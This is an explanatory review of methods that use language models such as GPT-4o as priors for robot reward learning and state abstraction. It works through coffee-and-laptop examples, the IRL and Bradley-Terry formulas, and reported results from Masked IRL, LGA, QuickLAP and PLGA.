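# Using language models as priors about people, so that robots and agents need less human input

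## Why learning from people takes so much data, and what a prior changes

In robotics and machine learning, reward learning means inferring what a person wants from examples, choices and corrections, so that nobody has to write the goal as a formula. It has long needed a lot of human input. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to reduce that amount with large language models (LLMs), which are pretrained on text and often images, and contain a good deal of common knowledge about what people tend to want. The LLM supplies a starting guess, or prior, and the person's input then corrects it.

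Suppose a person guides a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a table, along a curve that swings wide around an open laptop and brings the cup closer to the person. Most people would conclude that the robot should keep coffee away from laptops. But the record of the movement holds only positions and angles. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) starts from nearly this scene and notes that, from one such example, a robot could conclude that it should stay close to the human, avoid the laptop, do both, or produce curved paths.

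### Demonstrations, comparisons and reward functions

The guided movement is a demonstration, a recorded example of a person doing the task or guiding the robot through it. What the robot tries to recover from it is a reward function: a rule that scores behaviour by how well it matches what the person wants. Much of the literature builds this rule from features, which are measurable properties such as the distance between cup and laptop, and gives each feature a weight:

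$$R_w(\tau) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\phi_i(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, the whole path. $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the value of feature $i$ summed over every moment of the path, $w_i$ is the weight of that feature, and $k$ is the number of features. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses four features for the coffee task: horizontal distance to the laptop, horizontal distance to the human, height above the table, and how upright the cup stays. A positive weight on laptop distance means the person wants more distance from the laptop. The robot can measure the features but doesn't know the weights.

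Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the weights from demonstrations. To do this it needs some assumption about how a person's wishes turn into movements, and a very common one comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. People tend to show good paths, though not always the best one:

$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{\exp(R_w(\tau))}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(R_w(\tau'))$$

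$P(\tau \mid w)$ is the probability that a person with weights $w$ demonstrates trajectory $\tau$. $Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every trajectory $\tau'$ the arm could have taken, which makes the probabilities sum to one. A path that scores one unit higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The name comes from how the distribution is chosen. Of all the distributions whose average feature values match the person's, it has the highest entropy, meaning it assumes the least about everything else.

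Learning then means finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the slope of the log-likelihood as the feature values in the demonstrations minus those the current weights predict. If the person kept the cup 40 cm from the laptop on average and the current weights predict 25 cm, learning raises the weight on laptop distance until the prediction is also 40 cm.

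A comparison asks less of the person, who watches two behaviours and picks the better one. The usual model dates from 1952, when Bradley and Terry published it for paired comparisons in general. In the adaptation that *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) describes, the summed reward of each trajectory decides which one the person is likely to choose:

$$P(\tau_A \succ \tau_B \mid w) = \frac{\exp(R_w(\tau_A))}{\exp(R_w(\tau_A)) + \exp(R_w(\tau_B))}$$

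The left side is the probability that a person with weights $w$ prefers trajectory $\tau_A$ to trajectory $\tau_B$. This is the maximum-entropy formula with the sum reduced to two trajectories, so the probability depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the person picks at random; if they differ by 2, the person has an 88% chance of picking the better trajectory. Many papers also multiply the rewards by a constant $\beta$, called rationality, which sets how reliably the person picks the better trajectory.

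Demonstrations and comparisons place different demands on people. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that demonstrations require someone who can give good ones, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Moving a robot arm by hand is also tiring. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, gave a standard workload questionnaire to twelve people who answered comparisons and compared the results with those of twelve others who had guided an arm. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for the comparisons and 31.7 for the demonstrations. Overall workload was also lower for the comparisons, at 17.4 against 24.2, but with groups this small the difference could be chance. Comparisons are physically easy, but each one gives the robot little information.

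### Many rewards fit the same detour

A small calculation shows why the laptop example is ambiguous. Suppose the arm has only two routes, straight across or around. The detour takes the cup one unit further from the laptop and one unit closer to the human, who sits opposite. Let $w_L$ and $w_H$ be the weights on distance to the laptop and to the human. The detour then scores $w_L - w_H$ higher than the straight route.

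Someone who cares only about the laptop might have $w_L = 2$ and $w_H = 0$. Someone who only wants the coffee close by might have $w_L = 0$ and $w_H = -2$, and someone who cares a little about both might have $w_L = 1$ and $w_H = -1$. The difference $w_L - w_H$ is 2 in every case, so all of these people show the detour with probability 0.88, and a robot can't tell them apart from the demonstration. This matters once someone moves the laptop next to the person. A robot that learned to avoid the laptop keeps away from that side of the table, while a robot that learned to stay close to the person carries the coffee straight towards the laptop.

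This problem is as old as the field. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces IRL to Kalman's 1964 work on optimal control, and its modern form to Ng and Russell in 2000. It gives the simplest example of the ambiguity, a reward that is always zero, under which every behaviour is optimal. Maximum-entropy IRL handles that case, because a zero reward gives each of the two routes a probability of 0.5 and so fits the detour worse than the rewards above, but it doesn't break the tie among those rewards.

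Would more demonstrations help? Only if they differ in the right way. Ten more detours around the same laptop with the person in the same chair leave the tie exactly where it was. There is a stronger result, which *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates from earlier work. Imagine that the robot has a complete record of what the person would do in every state $s$ at every time $t$, written as $\pi_t(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$. All the rewards that produce this behaviour then have the form

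$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\nu_{t+1}(s')] + \nu_t(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, $\mathbb{E}_{s'}$ is the average over the next state $s'$, and $\nu$ is any function of state and time that ends at zero. "Any" is the important word. Each choice of $\nu$ gives another reward that explains the full record equally well, so the family is infinite even with unlimited data from one setting. Restricting the reward to a few weighted features shrinks the family a great deal, which is one reason why researchers like features, but somebody then has to choose the features.

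Demonstrations are also ambiguous because a person who is steering around the laptop, keeping the cup level and avoiding the table pays less attention to some of these than to others. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own rationality $\beta_i$ alongside its weight $w_i$, so that a demonstration depends on the products $\beta_i w_i$. If the cup passes the laptop at varying distances across several demonstrations, the weight may be close to zero because the person does not care about the distance, or the rationality may be close to zero because the person cared but was busy with the cup. The demonstrations cannot distinguish these explanations, because the product is the same in both. Conditional rules are just as hard to see in a few examples. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) includes a case in which the robot must avoid the laptop when carrying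 an open cup but may ignore it when the cup is closed, an exception that demonstrations with only an open cup cannot reveal.

When a robot picks the wrong explanation from those that fit, it has usually learned a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the few examples it saw but has nothing to do with what the person wants. The risk grows with the number of things the robot records. In the simulated coffee task in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), each trajectory has 21 states of 97 numbers each, or 2,037 numbers for one movement of a cup. A flexible model can find many accidental patterns in that much data. Peng and colleagues therefore tested the learned rewards in changed scenes, with the goal in a new place or the objects moved, where relying on an accidental pattern no longer works.

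### Why a comparison carries at most one bit

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information if both answers were equally likely beforehand. A comparison also has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit, and less if the robot could already predict the reply or if the person sometimes errs. *APReL* (2021), a software library for this kind of learning, gives the example of a car that speeds up at an intersection and another that slows down. The robot receives at most one bit from the person's choice and does not learn the reason for it.

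Hwang and colleagues describe preferences about a coffee mug using five features. For each feature, a simulated person wants more of it, wants less of it or does not care. That gives 242 possible sets of preferences, excluding the one where the person does not care about any feature. Identifying one of the 242 takes just under eight bits, so it requires at least eight comparisons, even if each is perfectly chosen and answered. If the person errs one time in ten, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits and the minimum rises to about fifteen comparisons. Real preferences also come in degrees, and a neural network that scores raw states has far more than five numbers to learn. Hwang and colleagues report that learning a single reward function from comparisons often takes thousands of queries.

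One response is to choose the questions carefully, which *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) recommends because each answer gives so little information. A prior reduces how much the robot has to learn in the first place.

### What a prior adds

Bayes' rule states how a starting guess and new evidence combine:

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

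Here $h$ is a hypothesis about what the person wants, such as one setting of the weights, and $D$ is the person's input. The prior, $P(h)$, is the probability of $h$ before taking $D$ into account, and the posterior, $P(h \mid D)$, is its probability afterwards. The maximum-entropy formula gives the likelihood, $P(D \mid h)$, for demonstrations, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it for comparisons. The sum in the denominator is over all hypotheses $h'$.

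In the two-route example, the demonstration had a likelihood of 0.88 under each of three hypotheses: avoiding the laptop, staying close to the person, and the mixture of the two. Equal likelihoods cancel, so the posterior odds among these hypotheses equal the prior odds, and only the prior can make one more probable than another.

A learner without an LLM also has a prior. Bayesian IRL, which *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces to Ramachandran and Amir in 2007, assigns a probability to every candidate reward, and researchers commonly start with equal probabilities. This is unrealistic because it treats a fondness for curved paths as no less likely than a fear of spilled coffee. An even prior also depends on how the candidates are listed. Splitting "protect the laptop" into "protect the keyboard" and "protect the screen" gives laptop protection two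 shares of the probability instead of one.

*LaMPP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed how a language model could fill this gap. It also cites concurrent work from 2022 that used language-model scores to select features and shape rewards. In the clearest of the *LaMPP* experiments, a simulated household robot had to find an object in an unfamiliar home, using a map that showed the rooms but not their contents. For each room, the researchers gave GPT-3 (2020) a sentence stating that the room has the object, then compared the probabilities it assigned to "plausible" and "implausible" as the next word. They used the result as the prior probability that the object was in that room. The robot went to the most likely room first, and combined the prior with evidence from its camera to decide whether it had found the object.

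With the language model's prior, the robot succeeded in 66.5% of cases, averaged over types of object, compared with 52.1% with a uniform prior. The success rate rose most for television sets and not at all for plants, which people keep in any room. A simpler method, in which GPT-3 ranked the rooms and the robot didn't weigh probabilities, reached 61.2%. When averaged over search episodes instead, the two methods were nearly level, at 65.9% and 65.3%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the language model's knowledge of where people keep things, rather than from weighing probabilities.

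The same method helped much less with recognising the steps of a task in instructional videos, where the share of correct steps rose from 44.4% to 45.7%. GPT-3 tended to return the steps in whatever order the prompt had listed them, and more than twenty rewordings did not fix this. Li and colleagues limited the harm by adding the model's probabilities to the counts from real videos as imaginary observations, so a poor prior would matter less as real data accumulated.

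*LaMPP* dealt with where things are and which step follows which. It is harder to predict what a person wants, because people differ, and the roboticist Andreea Bobu has been the most persistent advocate of using LLMs for that purpose. In an interview with Woods, *Human Centric Robot Learning with MIT CSAIL Assistant Professor Andreea Bobu*, she describes people as short of attention and patience, and the LLM as a source of human knowledge "that I can get for free". It is free in the sense that no person has to answer a question, but it can still be wrong. Her 2024 talk, *Learning a Lot from a Little*, names LLM priors and simulation as ways to amplify sparse data. Bobu is also a co-author of *Masked IRL*, of Peng and colleagues' paper and of both papers by Merker and colleagues, so much of the evidence about coffee cups and laptops comes from one research group and its collaborators, in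 variants of one scene.

There are several ways to get the prior from an LLM. The most direct is to ask it for hypotheses. Peng and colleagues gave GPT-4o the person's trajectory and the one the robot would choose under its current reward, and asked for the feature most likely to explain the difference. They treat each reply as a sample from the model's prior. With many samples, the share of replies that name a feature estimates its probability, and a feature that never comes up effectively has a probability of zero.

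An LLM can also output a probability as text, such as 70% for the danger of a spill. This works with any model that produces text, but reasons rated at 70% may not turn out to be true 70% of the time. *LaMPP* used token probabilities, which are taken directly from the model's distribution over the next word but change with the wording of the prompt.

A prior can also take the form of program code. After GPT-4o named a missing feature, Peng and colleagues had it write a function that computes the feature from the robot's raw data. IRL can then put a weight on a feature such as "distance to the laptop". The function also settles details that nobody discussed, such as whether height above the laptop counts as distance.

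Labels are the coarsest form of prior. An LLM can label whole behaviours in place of the human judge, or it can label features as relevant or irrelevant. Merker and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a description of the coffee task and had it label eight features, four of which were distances to irrelevant objects such as an apple and a fork. The robot then dropped the features labelled irrelevant from its analysis, so no later input could bring them back. *Asking Smarter Questions*, by the same researchers, uses a gentler version. The LLM estimates how likely each feature is to be irrelevant, and the higher that probability, the more strongly the prior pulls the feature's weight towards zero. Enough answers from the person can still move the weight away from zero.

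In that paper, Merker and colleagues started a simulated robot from ten demonstrations that had neglected one or two features, then let it ask for comparisons. Their prior kept what the demonstrations had taught about the well-covered features, discarded what they had taught about the neglected ones, and used the LLM's estimates for the irrelevant ones. Averaged over twenty configurations, the recovered reward was 13.0% higher than with the standard method after five comparisons and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gains generally came within the first ten comparisons. A variant with only the LLM's part of the prior beat the standard method but fell short of the full version, and the researchers attribute much of the gain to discarding misleading demonstration data. Their study with twelve real participants also found a clear benefit, but it does not test the LLM because they supplied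 the correct sorting of features themselves.

### Eight reasons for one detour

The size of the possible saving is easiest to see in an invented case. Suppose that the robot is considering eight reasons for the detour:

- a spill could ruin the laptop;
- the person wanted to keep the screen in view;
- a cable was in the way;
- the cup should pass close to the person;
- the cup should stay away from the edge of the table;
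- the person likes curved movements;
- the arm was easier to push that way;
- there was no reason at all.

The true reason is the danger of a spill. The robot asks the person whether that was the reason and repeats the question until it is 95% sure. The person answers correctly 90% of the time, and in this example every answer is yes.

It helps to work with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A yes has probability 0.9 if the spill was the reason and 0.1 if it was not, so each yes multiplies the odds by 9. With $p_0$ for the prior probability and $p_n$ for the probability after $n$ answers,

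$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = 9^n \cdot \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

The target of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1.

| Prior on the true reason | After 1 answer | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 (even) | 56.3% | 92.0% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 3 |
| 0.7 | 95.5% | 99.5% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8.3% | 45.0% | 88.0% | 98.5% | 4 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | never |

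A good prior saves the robot two answers out of three. If the prior gives the true reason a very small probability, the robot needs only one more answer than it would with a prior that favors no reason. But if the prior gives the true reason zero probability, no amount of human input can correct it, because nine times zero is still zero. A robot whose prior may not fit the person should therefore give every reason at least a small probability, including reasons absent from the LLM's output.

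The table makes the robot look better than it should, because the robot happens to ask about the true reason first. A robot with an even prior would not know which of the eight reasons to ask about. It starts with three bits of uncertainty, may stop with about 0.43 bits left, and gains at most 0.53 bits per answer, so it needs nearly five answers on average even with ideal yes-or-no questions. With a prior of 0.7 on one reason and the rest spread evenly, the starting uncertainty is 1.72 bits and the minimum falls to about two and a half answers. The prior therefore still roughly halves the number of answers needed, provided that reasons the LLM rates at 70% are true 70% of the time.

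The calculation also treats repeated answers as independent. Someone who misunderstood the question once will probably misunderstand it again, so the second and third yes should each multiply the odds by much less than 9. The same assumption applies when a robot uses the Bradley-Terry model and multiplies the probabilities of one person's successive choices.

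## Asking a language model which parts of a scene matter

One remedy for spurious correlations is a state abstraction, a description of the scene that keeps only what matters for the task. Engineers have usually designed these by hand for each task, but an LLM can make a first attempt from a single sentence.

### Reducing the picture before the robot learns

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to imitation learning, in which a robot copies a person's actions without inferring a reward function. In its opening example, a four-legged Spot robot picks up an orange and brings it to someone. The movement alone does not show whether the task was to grab an object, grab an orange or give an orange to a person. If the demonstration comes with the instruction "bring me a fruit", an LLM can work out that the type of object matters.

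The method, Language-Guided Abstraction (LGA), has three steps. First, software converts the camera image into a text list of the objects in view and their pixel positions. An LLM then receives the list and the person's instruction, and selects the entries relevant to the task. Finally, an image editor turns the selection back into an image in which the pixels of relevant objects are ones and all others are zeros.

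The robot learns a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to an action, from this reduced picture. Training minimises the squared difference between the policy's actions and those in the demonstrations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LGA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \pi(\hat f(s,\ell)) - a \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $s$ is the image, $\ell$ is the instruction, $a$ is the demonstrated action, $\pi$ is the policy and $\hat f$ stands for the three steps. Ordinary language-conditioned imitation uses $\pi(s,\ell)$, so the policy has to learn what the words mean as well as how to move. In LGA the instruction affects only the picture, so the robot can follow instructions that never came up in training. In one test, the robot had learned to fetch a tomato or an apple and then had to respond to "Bring me a fruit". LGA handled such cases better than ordinary imitation.

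Most of the experiments used VIMA, a simulated tabletop with 29 types of object in 81 colours and textures. For each instruction, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 110 yes-or-no questions, one for each object type and one for each colour or texture. The robot had thirteen tasks. In nine it moved an object to a given place, in two it rotated an object, and in two it swept a block along without touching something else. Some instructions were plain, such as "Bring me the red heart", while others required some thought, such as a request for something to drink water out of.

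Two baselines learned from the full image. One also received the instruction, and the researchers added noise to its demonstrations to help it handle new situations. The other received the outlines of the objects. LGA succeeded more often than both at every number of demonstrations from 10 to 50, and about as often as a version in which people selected the relevant features by hand.

Peng and colleagues measured how long eighteen people took to list the relevant objects and colours, once from scratch and once by correcting lists that GPT-4 had filled in. Correcting took significantly less time (p < 0.001), and using GPT-4's lists unchanged takes no human time. A program generated all the demonstrations in simulation, so the study shows that the robot needs fewer demonstrations but not how much time this would save a person giving them.

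GPT-4's lists contained some odd mistakes, probably because it judged each colour separately. For a consonant with a warm colour on it, it accepted dark red and green stripes but not red and green stripes. For a vowel with several colours on it, it accepted plain yellow. It also correctly counted T as a consonant, which the researchers' answer key had left out. Human corrections made little difference to the robot's success rate, so errors of this size seem harmless in tasks like these.

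The reduced picture also helped when the scene changed. For example, when a robot trained on red and blue objects was given pink ones or an extra object on the table, LGA outperformed the baseline with noisy demonstrations. On a real Spot robot, Peng and colleagues recorded one demonstration of bringing fruit and one of throwing away a drink, then swapped the objects and added distractors. They report that the robot completed both tasks consistently but give no success rates. Most failures came from the captioning software, which sometimes detected an object but could not describe it.

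An object dropped in this way is permanently missing from the reduced image, just as a reason with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. One variant of LGA avoids this by keeping the original image alongside the reduced one, and it was also more robust to changed scenes than the baseline.

LGA works best for things that have an outline and a name. Peng and colleagues note that relative position is hard to express this way, and they select features from single scenes rather than whole movements. But someone who wants a robot to keep coffee away from a laptop cares about the distance between them along the whole path. PLGA and ALGAE, two later methods by several of the same authors, look for unstated reasons like this. *Masked IRL* still starts from the instruction but selects among the numbers that describe the robot and its surroundings.

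### A mask that demonstrations can overrule

Hwang and colleagues released their method in November 2025 and presented it at ICRA, a robotics conference, in 2026. In their coffee task, the state has 19 numbers: three for the position of the gripper, nine for its rotation, three each for the positions of the human and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. GPT-4o receives the instruction and a description of these numbers, then goes through them one by one and marks whether the robot needs to attend to each. It returns a relevance mask, a list of 19 ones and zeros. For "Stay away from the laptop", an accurate mask has ones only among the numbers for the positions of the gripper and the laptop.

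The simplest way to use the mask is to multiply the state by it, so that every irrelevant number becomes zero. Hwang and colleagues call this explicit masking. If GPT-4o wrongly puts zeros on the laptop's position, the reward function receives the same input wherever the laptop stands, and no number of demonstrations can teach the robot to avoid it. Their own method, implicit masking, leaves the state intact and adds a penalty during training:

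$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(\tau,\ell,m)} \sum_{s\in\tau}\,\sum_{j=1}^{19}\,(1-m_j)\,\bigl|\,r_\theta(s^{(j)}\mid \ell) - r_\theta(s\mid \ell)\,\bigr|$$

$r_\theta(s\mid\ell)$ is the reward that a neural network with parameters $\theta$ gives to state $s$ under instruction $\ell$. $s^{(j)}$ is the same state with a random amount between 0 and 1 added to its $j$-th number, and $m_j$ is the mask's entry for that number. If $m_j$ is 1, the term disappears. If $m_j$ is 0, any change in the reward adds to the loss, so training pushes the network to give the same reward whatever the value of that number.

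The network minimises this penalty together with the usual maximum-entropy loss, which measures how well the reward explains the demonstrations:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{IRL}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(\theta)$$

With this objective, a wrong zero in the mask does less damage. If the distance to the laptop explains the demonstrations far better than anything else, the gain in the first term can outweigh the penalty in the second, and the reward still depends on the laptop's position. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strong the evidence has to be. It was 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot. Implicit masking works like a low prior probability, which a person's input can raise.

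An earlier workshop version, *Masked Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Language Conditioned Reward Learning* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and Bobu), squared the difference in reward instead of taking its absolute value. A squared penalty is very weak for small differences, whereas the absolute value keeps pushing them towards zero. Both versions use the mask only for training. Afterwards, the network takes the whole state and a new instruction, without needing another mask from GPT-4o.

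### How much data the masks saved

Of the 242 possible sets of preferences in the simulation, 50 involve one or two of the five features, 80 involve three, and 112 involve four or five. Hwang and colleagues trained a single network on 40 preferences and then fine-tuned it on 30 others. They measured its win rate, the share of pairs of new trajectories in which the learned reward is higher for the better one (guessing would give 50%).

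The claim of "up to 4.7 times less data" compares Masked IRL with LC-RL, a baseline with the same network and instructions but no masks. LC-RL has to infer from demonstrations alone which numbers each instruction concerns. On average, it needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match Masked IRL, which generalised well with as few as five per preference. Explicit masking needed at most 33% more demonstrations than implicit masking, so much of the reduction comes from having either kind of mask. The five demonstrations don't include the network's earlier training on 400 others, ten for each of 40 preferences.

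The two kinds of masking differed most when GPT-4o made the masks. With perfect masks, which the researchers derived from the true preferences, both beat LC-RL. With GPT-4o's masks, implicit masking still beat LC-RL, but explicit masking did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. Hwang and colleagues think explicit masking removed numbers that mattered. This is plausible, but their measurements of mask accuracy don't confirm it. For clear instructions about one feature, GPT-4o marked every relevant number, though about one in five of the numbers it marked was irrelevant. If it did remove relevant numbers, it must have done so for longer instructions that mention several features, which the accuracy measurements don't cover.

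The other headline figure is an improvement of "up to 15%". MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* describes this as identifying people's preferences up to 15% more often than comparable baselines, which is consistent with a gain in win rate. The paper does not tie the figure to a particular experiment. If the increase is relative, as at least one other percentage in the paper is, it would raise a win rate of 70% to about 80%.

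In simulation, the demonstrations were shortest paths that a program had randomly disturbed. Two experts guided the real arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations, 24 for each of 50 preferences. MIT AeroAstro reports 50 demonstrations, apparently confusing that number with the number of preferences. The researchers then tested the network on preferences it hadn't seen, giving it only an instruction. They measured regret, the amount of true reward lost by choosing the trajectory that the learned reward ranks highest. Regret was 44.8% lower than with LC-RL when GPT-4o made the masks, and 59.4% lower with perfect masks, so GPT-4o's errors removed about a quarter of the possible improvement. The learned rewards also varied less when the researchers added noise to irrelevant numbers, which is expected because the masking loss trains for that.

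### Working out what "Stay away" refers to

All this assumes the instruction names what matters, but people often leave that out because the situation seems to make it obvious. "Stay away" doesn't name an object, and "Table" doesn't indicate whether the robot should be near the table or far from it.

Hwang and colleagues use the demonstration to work out what the vague instruction leaves out. They give GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points, and ask for a fuller instruction that explains why the paths differ. In the coffee example, "Stay away" rules out a wish to keep the cup close to the person, and the detour around the laptop shows what to stay away from. If the path avoids two objects, GPT-5 returns an instruction for each, and both go into the training data.

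Working out which object a person wants to avoid takes some knowledge of shapes. The prompt contains an example in which the gripper passes high above the table and straight over the laptop. Since a laptop is flat, a person who wanted to avoid it would have gone around it. A table is bulky, so height counts as distance, and the correct interpretation is "Stay away from the table".

The test covered six preferences, which were to stay close to or away from the table, the laptop or the human, with ten demonstrations of each. GPT-5's suggestions included the right instruction in 76.4% of cases, and it rarely made more than one suggestion. A guess would be right about a third of the time for "Stay away", which could refer to any of the three objects, and half the time for "Table", which could mean staying close or staying away.

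Clarification also improved the masks. Of the numbers GPT-4o marked as relevant, 53% were actually relevant when the instruction was vague and 71% were after clarification, compared with 79% when the instruction was clear from the start. GPT-4o found 91% of the relevant numbers before clarification and 88% after, a difference that could be due to chance. A wrong clarification would reduce the share it finds, because the mask would then cover the wrong object.

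On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a win rate 21.4% higher than LC-RL with vague instructions. That difference reflects both the masks and the clarification, which also helped LC-RL. The researchers ran the clarification five times and trained on the most accurate run, which they could identify only because they knew the true preferences. A robot in someone's kitchen would have to use the result of its first run.

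### Combining a remark with a push

People also correct robots mid-task, by pushing the arm or grabbing the steering wheel, and often say something as they do it. Bobu lists a paper on learning from such corrections and speech together as accepted for the 2026 conference Robotics: Science and Systems. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents her group's method and tests it mainly on a simulated semi-autonomous car.

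Suppose the driver steers away from some traffic cones, which also moves the car off the centre of its lane. A robot that learns only from the steering changes the weight of each feature in proportion to how much the correction changed that feature. It correctly learns that the driver wants more distance from cones, but also wrongly learns that the driver cares less about staying in lane.

If the driver also says "Stay away from the cones!", QuickLAP sends the remark to GPT-4o twice, along with the changes in the features. The first call returns a relevance mask over the features. The second returns a suggested change $\mu_i$ for the weight of each feature, with a confidence $m_i$ between 0 and 1. Abi Nader and colleagues treat the suggestion as a noisy measurement of what the driver wants. By Bayes' rule, the log-probability of a new weight $w_i$, given the current weight $w_i^t$, is then

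$$w_i\,\Delta\Phi_i \;-\; \frac{\Lambda_i}{2}\,(w_i-w_i^t)^2 \;-\; \frac{\bigl(\mu_i-(w_i-w_i^t)\bigr)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} \;+\; \text{constant}$$

The first term comes from the steering, where $\Delta\Phi_i$ is the change in feature $i$. The second is the prior, which holds the weight near its current value with strength $\Lambda_i$. The third comes from the remark, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of GPT-4o's suggestion, which is small if the confidence is high. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update:

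$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t + \frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i\,\sigma_i^2 + 1}$$

If a correction raises the cone-distance feature by 0.5, GPT-4o suggests raising the weight by 2, and $\Lambda_i = 1$, the size of the update depends on the confidence $m_i$. With a scaling constant of 1, the variance is roughly $((1-m_i)/m_i)^2$. At a confidence of 0.9, the weight rises by 1.98, almost exactly what GPT-4o suggested. It rises by 1.25 at a confidence of 0.5 and by only 0.52 at 0.1, which is close to the 0.5 that the correction alone would have produced.

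The mask acts through $\Lambda_i$. If GPT-4o marks lane position as irrelevant, the prior's variance for that weight becomes about a million times smaller, so the steering hardly changes it. This lasts for one correction, and the driver's next remark can make the weight adjustable again. The method also limits the suggested change to five times the change in the feature, so a remark about something the correction did not affect has no influence on the weights.

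In the driving simulations, a program made four corrections per run, each with one of six phrases that ranged from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone". The table shows the error in the learned weights, averaged over the phrases.

| Scene | Steering only | Steering with mask | QuickLAP | Reduction against steering only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 | 70% |
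| Two lanes, cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 | 87% |
| Three lanes, cone, puddle and car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 | 23% |
| Four lanes, several of each | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 | 35% |

Abi Nader and colleagues summarise their results as a reduction of over 70%, but it reached that level only in the two simplest scenes, and the 87% figure has a large margin of error. In a simulated task with a robot arm, the reduction was 56%. The mask alone helped in the scenes with few features, but it helped little in the others and hardly at all with the arm. Most of the improvement came from the suggestion of how far to change each weight.

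QuickLAP seems to reduce the number of corrections people need to make. The average error was lower after one correction with a remark than after four corrections without remarks. Even "Be careful." reduced the final error from 0.51 to 0.28, compared with 0.17 for the phrase that named the cone. GPT-4o could interpret such vague phrases only because the prompt included the changes in the features. When the prompt left those changes out, the error was much higher.

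In simulation, a version that used only GPT-4o's suggestion in the update did about as well as the full method. But when fifteen non-experts corrected the car with a real steering wheel, the full method had a significantly lower error than either the suggestion alone (p = .015) or the steering alone (p = .040), and participants preferred it to both. They said things like "move to the right lane", which doesn't correspond to any of the features, and one told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it. Participants were teaching a driving style the researchers had shown them rather than their own preferences.

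The participants also found the full method more understandable and collaborative than learning from steering alone, but not significantly easier to use. Each correction takes more effort and more time when people have to speak as well as steer. In the researchers' studies, recording the remark, transcribing it and calling GPT-4o twice took roughly three to six seconds. That delay may be acceptable for a slow robot arm, but a car at 50 km/h travels at least 40 metres before the remark has any effect.

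## Inferring the reason behind a demonstration or a choice

Most people don't explain a demonstration while they give it, though the driver in QuickLAP commented on each correction, and Masked IRL had at least a vague instruction to start from, such as "Stay away". Someone who steers a robot around a power drill on the way to the bin may have said only "throw away the can", which doesn't mention the drill. An LLM can suggest a plausible reason for the detour, but it may not be the person's actual reason. Methods that rely on such suggestions check them in very different ways, and some hardly check them at all.

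### Two demonstrations the instruction cannot tell apart

LGA would remove the drill from the robot's picture of the scene, because nothing in the instruction makes it relevant. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) extended LGA to unstated preferences. Its method, PLGA, looks for two demonstrations of the same task in which the person behaved differently and the instruction doesn't explain why.

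The software compares demonstrations in pairs. It keeps a pair if the distance between the two trajectories is above a threshold (0.2 in the experiments) and LGA reduces both starting scenes to the same picture. The person must then have reacted to something that LGA removed. For example, one scene has a drill on the floor and the other has a shirt. The paths differ, but both reduced pictures show only the can and the bin.

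GPT-4 then receives a list of what the two scenes have in common and a list of what differs. The prompt tells it that the user took a different trajectory in each scene and asks for the most likely preferences behind the change, each with a confidence score, so that all the scores sum to 1. These scores are a prior over reasons, and the robot computes their entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

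Here $p_i$ is the score of the $i$-th preference. Entropy is low when one preference stands out and high when several are about equally likely. The robot adopts the most likely preference if the entropy is below a threshold of 1.0, and asks the person to describe the preference in words if it is above. With natural logarithms, scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.80, so the robot does not ask. Five equally likely preferences have an entropy of 1.61, so the robot asks. The first set of scores has an entropy of 1.16 in bits, so a robot that measured entropy in bits would ask in that case too.

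Finally, GPT-4 goes through the object types and colours one by one, as in LGA, but with a preference such as "avoid electronics" added to the prompt. The robot then learns its policy from an image that still includes the drill.

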